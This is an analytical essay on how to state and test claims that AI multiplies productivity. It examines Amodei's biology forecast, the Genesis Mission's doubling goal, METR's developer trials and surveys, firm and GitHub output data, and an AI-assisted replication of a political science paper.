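# How to define and test claims that AI multiplies a capability

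## What a claim of multiplied capability has to state

A multiplier claim is a claim that artificial intelligence (AI) raises a measurable quantity by a stated factor over what it would have been without that AI. The quantity can be the speed at which a programmer completes a task, the number of new materials a laboratory produces in a year, or the pace of a whole science. Company executives, government departments and individual researchers make such claims, with factors ranging from well under two to a hundred.

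Nobody can test a multiplier until its author has said what AI multiplies, against what baseline and for how long. Claims that seem to contradict one another often concern different quantities. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) compare a forecast of vastly faster biology with an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, the output that a whole economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He also left out any effect of AI on the process of science because he expected no large advances of that sort within ten years.

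### Three claims and their wording

The forecast about biology comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. The essay describes what might happen if the technology turns out well, and predicts that AI will help biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years. It compares this progress with what "human biologists would have achieved" in the longer period. Fifty years in 5 and 100 years in 10 are both a tenfold rate, but the ranges, read loosely, allow anything from fivefold (50 years in 10) to twentyfold (100 years in 5).

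The essay also makes a claim that can be tested by counting discoveries. Amodei holds that a small number of major discoveries, many of them tools and techniques such as CRISPR gene editing, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that about one is made each year. He guesses that powerful AI could raise that rate at least tenfold. A measurable version of this claim is that biology will produce about 100 discoveries of that rank in the ten years after powerful AI exists, compared with the 10 or so that unaided humans would have made.

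Amodei assumes that ten times as many of these discoveries would make progress ten times as fast. If the discoveries drove half of progress and the other half kept its old pace, biology as a whole would move only 5.5 times as fast. He argues that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from them, which may well be right, but the speedup then depends heavily on how quickly it follows. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to wait for others.

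The second claim belongs to the Genesis Mission, a United States programme, under the Department of Energy, to apply AI across the sciences. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025. His executive order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), contains no doubling target. The target came from the department's press release, which, as McKenzie (2025) reported the next day, gave the aim as to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". The object of the doubling has moved around since:

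- On the mission's website, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, it is the productivity and impact of "American research and innovation".
- In the Department of Energy's *Genesis University Summit Breakout Summaries Report* (2026) it is "U.S. research and development productivity", and impact has dropped out.
- In November 2026 Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, spoke of doubling the productivity and impact of the trillion dollars that the country spends on research and development each year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

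These are different quantities (a good deal of that trillion dollars pays for product engineering that few people would call science), and none of these documents contains a metric or a starting value. The executive order requires a yearly report on outcomes, including "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", but it gives no baseline either. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) offers "a simple measure of success" for its wider recommendations on American science: a decade from now, researchers should feel free to pursue vital questions that they could not pursue before. This is a decent aspiration, but it includes no number. MeriTalk reports that at the November event, Gil and two laboratory directors declined to tie success to any single outcome. The first-year figures Gil gave (more than 5,000 proposals,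 297 projects, $2.5 billion in contributions from partners) describe what went into the mission.

A target of doubling in ten years means growth of about 7.2% a year, so whatever quantity is measured should be about 41% above its starting value after five years.

The third claim, made by individual researchers in social science and other fields, is that AI has made them ten times as productive. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Seven of them put the gain in the value of their work at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could check public results of the work for two of the seven, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two more and lacked the information to judge another two. The remaining respondent did seem to have AI agents doing an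 impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was better described as one of speed or quantity than of value. Seven people from a convenience sample cannot show how common such exaggeration is, but their cases show that "tenfold" alone doesn't establish what increased or whether the gain was that large.

### The parts of a testable claim

A checkable claim has seven parts: the quantity, its unit, the population it covers, the counterfactual baseline (the level or rate the quantity would have had without the AI), the period, the factor with its uncertainty, and the result that would refute the claim. The table lists these parts for the three claims. Italics mark suggestions for parts that a claim, as stated, leaves open.

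| Part | Amodei on biology | Genesis Mission | A researcher's "tenfold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Major discoveries | *Research results of one named kind* | *Value of finished work* |
| Unit | Discoveries per year | *Results per inflation-adjusted dollar* | *Months of unaided work that one month with AI replaces* |
| Population | Biology and medicine | US research and development | One person |
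| Baseline | Human biologists alone, about 1 a year | *The same spending without AI* | *The same person without AI* |
| Period | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | *November 2025 to November 2035* | *One stated month* |
| Factor | About 10; *5 to 20* | 2; *interval to be stated* | 10; *interval to be stated* |
| Refuting result | *Fewer than 50 such discoveries in the ten years* | *A 2035 estimate whose whole interval lies below 2* | *Independent judges put the month's work well below ten unaided months* |

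The baseline causes the most trouble because nobody observes it. For the Genesis Mission, it matters whether "double" means twice the 2025 level of productivity or twice what it would have been in 2035 without AI. The White House science office says that scientific productivity has slowed even as investment has grown. Suppose that, without AI, productivity would fall by 2% a year. By 2035 it would be at 82% of its 2025 level, and doubling that would give only 1.63 times the 2025 level. To reach twice the 2025 level, AI would have to multiply productivity by nearly 2.5. Extra spending also complicates the baseline, because it can produce extra results without AI. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* puts federal agencies' commitments at more than $5 billion.

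Parts of the programme meet the standard. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* presses the department for quantifiable outcomes and points to one existing example, the nuclear energy challenge, which aims to halve schedules and cut reactors' operating costs by more than 50%. Slides published by Argonne National Laboratory (2026) list "Grand promises without quantitative Phase I baselines" among the things that will not win funding, so applicants face a stricter rule than the mission has set for its own headline goal.

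### Four kinds of multiplier

Even with a baseline, "productivity" can mean at least four things. A task speed-up is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Value uplift is the factor by which AI raises the value of a person's or team's work, as distinct from its speed. An output multiplier is the factor by which AI raises the number of finished results of a stated kind per person or per year. A progress multiplier is how many times faster a whole field or laboratory advances with AI than without it.

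An invented example gives a different number for each. A researcher works 240 days a year, and each finding takes her 60 days, 25 on data analysis and 35 at the bench. AI cuts the analysis to 5 days.

- The task speed-up for analysis is 25/5, or 5.
- A finding now takes 40 days, so she completes six a year where she used to complete four. The output multiplier is 1.5.
- She was already working on her four best questions. If the two extra findings are worth half as much as the others, the value of her year rises from 4 units to 5, an uplift of 1.25.
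- Ten such researchers make up the field. Their joint output rises from 40 findings to 60, but other scientists build on a finding only after a shared facility has confirmed it, and the facility can handle 44 a year. Confirmed findings rise from 40 to 44, a progress multiplier of 1.1.

The facility is a bottleneck because AI does not speed up that step, which limits the gain for the whole process. All four numbers are correct, and any of them could appear in a press release.

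In METR's survey, the same respondents gave a median of 3 for speed and medians between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on how the question was worded. METR attributes the difference to substitution, in which people take on tasks that AI has made quick, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data, which would have taken a long time by hand but does not matter much to the project. Substitution also makes "speed-up" ambiguous, because one can average over the tasks a person would have done anyway or over the tasks they do with AI. The second average tends to be higher.

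Official statements about the Genesis Mission vary even more. In February 2026, three months after the department promised a doubling, Gil spoke of accelerating research a hundredfold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). One question for applicants in the Argonne slides is which 10-year problem they could solve in 2 years, a fivefold speedup. In *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18*, Duraisamy (2026) observed that talk of doubling productivity is usually about speed, and objected that trust is the harder problem, because validating a model properly takes years of sustained effort. Validation here corresponds to the shared facility in the earlier example.

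*A Genesis Mission Roadmap for AI-Accelerated National Breakthroughs*, a set of slides from an advisory subcommittee (Garimella, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), proposes to accelerate fusion development "10 to 100x" but states no baseline. The same slides describe the effort as bringing fusion forward by five years, with a first US pilot plant by 2035. If 2035 already reflects the five-year gain, the plant would otherwise have come in 2040, so nine years of work from 2026 replace fourteen, a factor of about 1.6. The two figures need not conflict, because the slides mention AI models that cut a simulation from hours to milliseconds, a speed-up in the millions for that task, while crews still have to build the plant. The subcommittee's plan for permanent magnets includes a goal that is much easier to check, a tenfold reduction in experiments, although the subcommittee would still need to specify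 which experiments it means and per what result.

### Jumps, acceleration and explosive growth

A factor also doesn't specify what happens to growth afterwards. In a one-time jump, the level rises and growth then returns to its earlier rate. In sustained acceleration, the growth rate itself rises and stays higher. Explosive growth is many times faster than the historical rate, but authors differ on how many times, so the term means little without a number.

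If a field yields 10 findings a year and its output grows by 3% a year, AI might double the level of output once, to 20 findings a year, with growth continuing at 3%. Or it might double the growth rate to 6% without changing current output. The table represents explosive growth as 30% a year, ten times the old rate, but this figure is only illustrative.

| Findings in year | No AI, 3% growth | One-time doubling, then 3% | Growth of 6% | Growth of 30% |
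|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 23.2 | 13.4 | 37 |
| 10 | 13.4 | 26.9 | 17.9 | 138 |
| 25 | 20.9 | 41.9 | 42.9 | 7,056 |

The 6% path overtakes the one-time doubling when 10 × 1.06^t exceeds 20 × 1.03^t, which happens after t = ln 2 / ln(1.06/1.03), or about 24 years. Its running total of findings takes nearly 40 years to catch up. If growth were 30% instead of 6%, the path would overtake the one-time doubling after about three years. At 6%, the one-time jump is therefore worth more to the field for a generation, and the permanent doubling of its growth rate is worth more after that.

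The slower path is also hard to detect as it happens. Over the first five years, the field would produce about 55 findings without AI and about 60 on the 6% path, but totals of that size vary by about seven in either direction by chance alone.

A one-time jump can also look like a lasting acceleration if it is spread over several years. If scientists take ten years to adopt the tools, a single doubling spread evenly over the decade raises the field's growth from 3% to about 10.4% a year, after which growth returns to 3%. "Double within a decade" fits both this path and a lasting acceleration, and only data from after 2035 could distinguish them.

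The definition of productivity can determine whether a claim of doubling is plausible before anyone collects data, and the Genesis Mission's wording fits two definitions. Agrawal and colleagues use one from earlier work on research productivity, ω = (Ȧ/A)/S, where A is the stock of ideas, Ȧ the number of new ideas added per year and S the number of scientists. Doubling ω with the same number of scientists doubles the growth rate of knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues would call even a rise from 2% to 4% "transformational", because even small gains in long-run growth have historically been hard to achieve. They set explosive scenarios aside because models of this kind produce them too easily. The other definition is results per dollar. Doubling that, with spending on its old path, doubles the yearly number of results but leaves their growth rate unchanged.

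### Dates, thresholds and wide intervals

A falsification test is an observation, named in advance, that would show a claim to be false. A claim with no date cannot fail, because its defenders can always ask for more time. Amodei's forecast has a similar problem because the forecast period begins only when "powerful AI" exists. He sums up this system as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026. If biology in 2034 has barely changed pace, a defender can reply that powerful AI has not arrived. Amodei lists properties that such a system must have, so the fix is simple in principle. Someone has to use those properties, without looking at biology, to judge when the period began. Some outcomes also cannot be observed until the period is over. Amodei notes that scientists might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years and not know it yet.

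The Genesis Mission, by contrast, sets a deadline but no threshold. The list for the yearly report includes publications, prototypes and "advances", and at least one of these will very probably have doubled by 2035. Publications are the most likely to double, because AI makes papers easier to write whether or not they contain more science.

A fully specified claim can still remain unsettled if there is too little data. If the field with 10 findings a year produces 14 in its first year with AI, the best estimate of the multiplier is 1.4. Assuming findings arrive independently and at random, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.2. That interval includes no effect, a doubling and a tripling, so it would be accurate to report either that the data are "consistent with a doubling" or that they show no significant effect. Pooling ten similar fields, with 100 findings before and 140 after, narrows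 the interval to between 1.08 and 1.81, which excludes both no effect and a doubling.

More data reduces only random error. In METR's study of early 2025, participants overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. Asking ten times as many people the same question would have measured the average belief more precisely, but it would not have corrected this error.

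## Software developers: timed tasks and released products

Programmers took up generative AI earlier than people in most other occupations, and their software tools record much of their work. Researchers can therefore test the claim that AI makes developers twice as productive in several ways, and the result depends heavily on what they measure. They can measure how long a task takes, how much code a developer submits, how often a project releases a new version, or how many people use the product.

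### A randomized trial from early 2025

The 16 experienced developers who misjudged AI's effect by 40 points were taking part in a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). They completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average, with codebases averaging 1.1 million lines. Each developer listed real work that needed doing, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on that task. Defining the tasks first matters because AI can increase the amount of code or the number of submissions without any more work getting done, whereas a task defined in advance stays the same.

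METR measured the percentage change in average task time when AI was allowed rather than barred. On this scale, a doubling of speed is −50%. The developers forecast −24%, while economists and machine-learning specialists who read the study design forecast −39% and −38% respectively. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. They therefore thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI, when they were working 0.84 times as fast.

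The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this. That figure also measures the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than the effect of using it. In the screen recordings METR labelled, developers did not use AI on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the 19% slowdown and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, developers' deep familiarity with their own code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and project knowledge that the AI did not use. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. A newcomer to a small project would face few of these obstacles. The result comes from one demanding setting,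 and most participants used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

The error in perception may have persisted with later models. The developers' predicted times correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI, so they could judge fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI changed the time needed. Some reported that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may well feel faster, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

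### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026 as changes in time. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed factor, so an 18% saving is 1/0.82, or 1.22.

| Group | Change in time (interval) | Speed factor (range) |
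|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| 10 returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both of the later ranges include 1, so neither group shows a clear speed-up. Both also stop well short of 2, so the data exclude a doubling for the tasks these people submitted, as METR timed them.

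METR's results can't rule out a multiplier for developers in general, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were the most likely to be missing. More developers than before refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

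As a rough calculation, suppose a returning developer does her submitted tasks 1.22 times as fast with AI and her withheld tasks ten times as fast. If the withheld tasks would have filled 20% of her working time without AI, her overall speed factor is 1/(0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 1.5. For the factor to reach 2, the withheld tasks would have to fill 44% of that time. For a new developer, whose submitted tasks barely sped up, they would have to fill 53%. METR believes that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, so shares that high seem unlikely for most participants. They are quite possible among the people who declined to join, whose work nobody timed.

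Two further problems probably hid some of the gain. Participants were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the average time without AI was too low. Other participants ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long each had taken. A developer who completes two tasks side by side in an hour and reports an hour for each has doubled her output, but her reported times show no speed-up.

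Some developers chose different kinds of work because AI was good at it. This could bias the results in the other direction, because time saved on those tasks may be worth less than the same time saved elsewhere. Based partly on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

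### Cheaper trials that people will join

Every alternative that METR lists has a drawback. Short, intensive experiments at higher pay might persuade more people to give up AI for a few days. If everyone received the same fixed tasks, nobody could withhold any, but the tasks would no longer be the developers' own work. METR could also assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would reduce the withholding of tasks, but it would deter even more of the people who refuse to work without AI and make the estimate less precise.

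Another proposal would let every developer use AI. One group would do a set of tasks with the current model, and a different group would do the same tasks with its successor. Fifty one-hour tasks at $150 an hour would cost $7,500 per model, little enough to repeat with every major release. If completion times varied as much as in the 2025 trial, fifty tasks would give a result accurate to within a factor of about 1.4. This could distinguish a doubling from no change but would miss a gain of 20%.

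Such a series would measure the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over unaided work. Older tasks with recorded human times could provide an unaided baseline, but many are now so easy for AI that a person adds little. The measured gain would also probably exceed the gain in ordinary work, because experimenters want tasks that are easy to grade, and AI companies train their models on such tasks.

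### Faster work and more valuable work

METR's survey of technical workers avoids the problem of refusals because nobody has to give up AI to take part. In one version of its question about value, METR asks respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, it asks how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. Both versions direct respondents' attention to results rather than hours saved.

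METR gives an example of how much substitution can inflate a reported speed-up. A researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. If the rest of the week is unchanged, the average speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, but the researcher's project gains only one small website. METR suspects that people calculate speed-ups this way quite often, including the Anthropic employees who reported gains in the company's surveys.

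The median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. In the early 2025 trial, participants believed in a gain close to the March 2025 figure while AI slowed them down. The two groups did different work, and the survey question concerned value, so the trial doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but it makes their later figures hard to accept as stated.

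Sixteen people's error, in one setting and with older tools, is far too little evidence for correcting the survey's speed estimates. In the trial, felt speed was about 1.5 times measured speed (1.25/0.84). Dividing the survey's median speed of 3 by 1.5 would give 2, which happens to be the number in dispute.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. They may be better calibrated or may be overcorrecting, and METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. That is consistent with a substantial gain, but the answers varied wildly, and an employee's willingness to pay is a poor measure of value that mostly goes to the employer. METR recommends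 that companies tracking their own progress ask managers or productivity researchers about employees' value, instead of asking employees about their own.

### A company that set out to double its output

Records of actual work avoid the errors of memory. The most detailed case comes from a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told its developers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the firm's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

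The firm hit its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The mandate's measure, which also counts engineers in months when they submitted nothing, rose by a factor of 2.31.

This before-and-after ratio includes the effects of everything else that changed at the firm. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If an adopter goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those coworkers go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, rather than 1.5. The method works because developers started using AI at different times. It assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same path as their coworkers, and flat trends before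 adoption support this assumption without proving it.

He and colleagues' main estimate from this comparison is a multiplier of 1.46 at the level of AI use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising as use accumulated. With looser controls for company-wide change, the multiplier was 1.51 after three months and 1.99 after nine. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted, give average multipliers of 1.14 and 1.18, and neither is statistically different from no gain at the 5% level.

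He and colleagues argue that the stricter methods understate a gain that grows over time, because those methods attribute the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the estimated gain depend on a modelling choice. About a third of the developers in the never-adopted group submitted at least one pull request that the firm labelled as AI-authored, so the comparison group was not entirely free of AI, which would make the estimates too low.

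A public target gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests. He et al. checked for this and found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, while the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The doubling was therefore probably not just a result of splitting up work. But the longer code may just be wordier, and without the firm's bug tracker He et al. could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or ones that AI had just introduced.

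The strain showed up in code review, where a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The firm coped by expanding automated AI review from 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a human review with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Among pull requests that got such a review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge or closure in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise.

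The share of changes that developers later reversed, a crude measure of quality, stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues say they cannot rule out hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. Data from other firms are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that in data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers, individual gains lasted into May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than those gains.

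The firm's conditions were also close to ideal for gains from AI. It set no limit on spending for AI tools, and spending on the main one rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Many of its code repositories were new, and the gain from adoption was 44% in those created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. That difference fits the slowdown METR measured in mature projects. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

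### From code to releases

A merged pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, from lines of code to finished releases. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal records to find when each developer first used a given tool. They then matched each adopter to a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately.

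The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task alone and submit a finished pull request. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a single recorded change to the code, and a release is a packaged, numbered version of the software.

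| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not applicable | 1.3 times |

The often-quoted 180% rise in coding activity is the figure for commits in the last column. It adds together effects measured on different groups, including developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group has shown the whole rise. It also averages each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as a full-time professional. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers gained 217% and the most active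 quarter 62%. The average gain was 109%, but weighting the four groups by their earlier output gives a rise of roughly 70% in total commits.

Demirer and colleagues tested whether the gains simply reflect busy periods, when people both try new tools and write more code, by running the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a long-run rise of 23% in commits. Busy periods may therefore explain some of the measured AI gain, but not most of it. The comparison group comes from the previous year, so the measured gain could also include the effects of other changes between the two years.

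Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of bottlenecks. Each step in production combines the output of the step before with human effort, such as reviewing changes or deciding what to release. If AI multiplies the incoming material by A and human effort stays fixed, the output of the step rises by a factor of

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ measures how strongly the step depends on incoming material, and σ measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. A σ this far below 1 means material and effort are poor substitutes, so twice as much code is of little use without more people to check it.

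Applied step by step, the formula predicts that most of the gain is lost before release. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The predicted factor is 1.55 for files, 1.30 for commits, 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for projects and 1.09 for releases, reasonably close to the measured values. Even if A is infinite, so that writing code takes no effort, the predicted factor for releases is still only 1.09. On these assumptions, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the increase in releases that faster coding could.

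The model makes the strong assumptions that two parameters fit every step and that developers do not spend the time they save on reviewing or testing, though real developers surely do to some extent. Agents also help with the later steps directly, and their measured effects on files, commits and pull requests are larger than the model predicts from code-writing alone. The bottleneck can therefore move as tools improve.

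Treating the autocomplete and agent estimates as independent gives a 95% interval of about 21% to 40% for the combined gain in releases, far below the 100% that a doubling requires. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users and hardly at all among users of GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex, though different kinds of people chose each tool. The release figure also covers only developers who had made a release in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample. A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains, so a team that publishes monthly could put twice as much into each version without changing the count.

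He and colleagues and Demirer and colleagues reach different conclusions about why the gains grow over time. At the firm, output rose with each developer's accumulated use. But when He and colleagues tested a fake model release as a check, they found as large an effect as for the real ones, so they could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. Demirer and colleagues credit the models. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain levelled off and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Early autocomplete users, whose underlying model did not change, showed no such rise. The cause matters for forecasts because gains from practice should level off once people have learned the tools, whereas gains from better models can continue as long as the models improve.

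### From releases to users

Demirer and colleagues also counted new software in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store took in between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. New apps on Google's Play Store rose after a long decline, from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 a month in 2026. New releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

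Demirer and colleagues found no accompanying rise in use. Total downloads of each month's new apps in their first three months, or total ratings for Apple apps, were flat or falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

This is weaker evidence against a productivity gain than it seems. People have limited time for apps, so total downloads might stay flat even if every new app were excellent, and a large number of new apps makes each one harder to find. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the additional apps are worse or merely undiscovered. They argue that better-matched apps would at least have attracted modest audiences. That seems right for apps meant for the public, but the argument applies less to a tool built for a single office. Their data also leave out software that companies write for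 internal use, which may account for much of the value.

### What would refute a doubling

"Developers are twice as productive" is a different claim at each link in the chain, and each version needs its own test.

| Link | What a doubling predicts | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| Timed tasks | Half the time for work that developers would have done anyway | A speed factor whose whole interval lies below 2, in a trial that includes the people and tasks now missing |
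| Value | One month's work with AI is worth two months' without | Outside judges who do not know which work used AI value the month at clearly less than two |
| Pull requests | Twice as many, of similar size and difficulty, as the same developers would submit without AI | An interval wholly below 2 after at least nine months of use |
| Sound code | Twice as many changes that survive review and use, for the same total hours | Extra reviewing and repairs bring the factor for the whole team below 2 |
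| Releases | Twice as much released software per developer | An interval below 2, with the content of each release taken into account |
| Use | Twice the benefit to users per developer | Use and users' own valuations of the software stay well below double after a year or more |

Only the claims about timed tasks and releases have come close to failing their tests, and both results have limits. METR's intervals lie below 2 for the tasks that developers agreed to submit. Demirer and colleagues' interval for releases lies far below 2 for active public developers, as long as the average release has not grown much. For pull requests, the firm's raw count passed 2, the study's main causal estimate did not, and its estimate at nine months was almost exactly 2, so both defenders and critics of the claim could cite the study. Nobody has run the blind comparison of value, although it would need little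 more than two sets of finished work and a few experienced judges.

All of these results are also specific to the tools developers were using at the time. The developers in Demirer and colleagues' agent study adopted their tools in 2025, and the firm's records stop in April 2026. Those data can refute a claim about the tools of that period, but testing a claim about this autumn's models would require new measurements at every link.

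## Academic research: the claim of a tenfold gain

Research, like software, passes through several stages, and the later ones take longer to observe. A statistical analysis may take a week, a paper may take a year, and researchers can need a decade to judge whether the paper mattered to their field. Most of the evidence for a tenfold gain concerns the analysis stage.

The claim comes from Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford University. In *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* (2026), he describes his new laboratory of more than ten research fellows, each working with the coding agent Claude Code. Because the claim is about the present, others can test it now, but he doesn't say what has risen tenfold. His examples mostly concern how quickly his group completes projects. For a hundredfold gain, however, he wants a hundred times the knowledge and warns against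 merely writing a hundred times as many papers.

The Roots of Progress Institute published the essay in a series that OpenAI funds with a grant, and the institute says it keeps editorial independence. OpenAI gains if people believe such claims, although the tool Hall praises comes from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Hall also put the material for his main example online, and a doctoral student checked it by hand, so readers don't have to take his word for it.

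### A published study, extended in under an hour

The example is a study of voting by mail that Hall and three colleagues published in 2020. Counties in California, Utah and Washington switched in different years to mailing every registered voter a ballot. The researchers estimated the policy's effect on turnout and the parties' vote shares by comparing changes in counties that had switched with changes over the same period in counties that had not.

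Hall gave Claude Code the paper and asked it to reproduce the results and add the elections since 2018. The agent collected election results and census figures, worked out when each county had switched, ran the analysis and drafted a new paper. It reproduced all twelve coefficients in the original's main tables exactly. The job took under an hour, compared with several months for the original paper.

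Taken literally, this is a speed-up of several hundred, since three months of full-time work is about 480 hours. But the original team had to find the question, notice that the staggered switch made it answerable, and build the dataset, whereas Claude started with all of that. The time taken by the doctoral student, Graham Straus, is a better baseline because he repeated the extension by hand. Hall released Claude's paper on 3 January 2026, and Straus dated his audit 8 January. If Straus worked on it for five full days, the speed-up for this task is still about 40, or somewhat more because he did not write a paper. Most of that saving disappears if somebody has to check the agent's work every time as thoroughly as Straus did.

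### What the hand audit found

Straus and Hall (2026), in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, found few mistakes where Claude followed the original design. Claude correctly dated the switch to voting by mail for 29 of 30 California counties, and Straus had also got the remaining county wrong at first. For the elections both covered, Claude's figures matched Straus's almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.999. Claude left out the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington. The table gives the estimated effects of voting by mail in percentage points.

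| Effect on | Original, 1996–2018 | Claude's extension to 2024 | Straus, Claude's definition | Straus, corrected definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share (allowing for curved county trends) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Turnout (simplest version) | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

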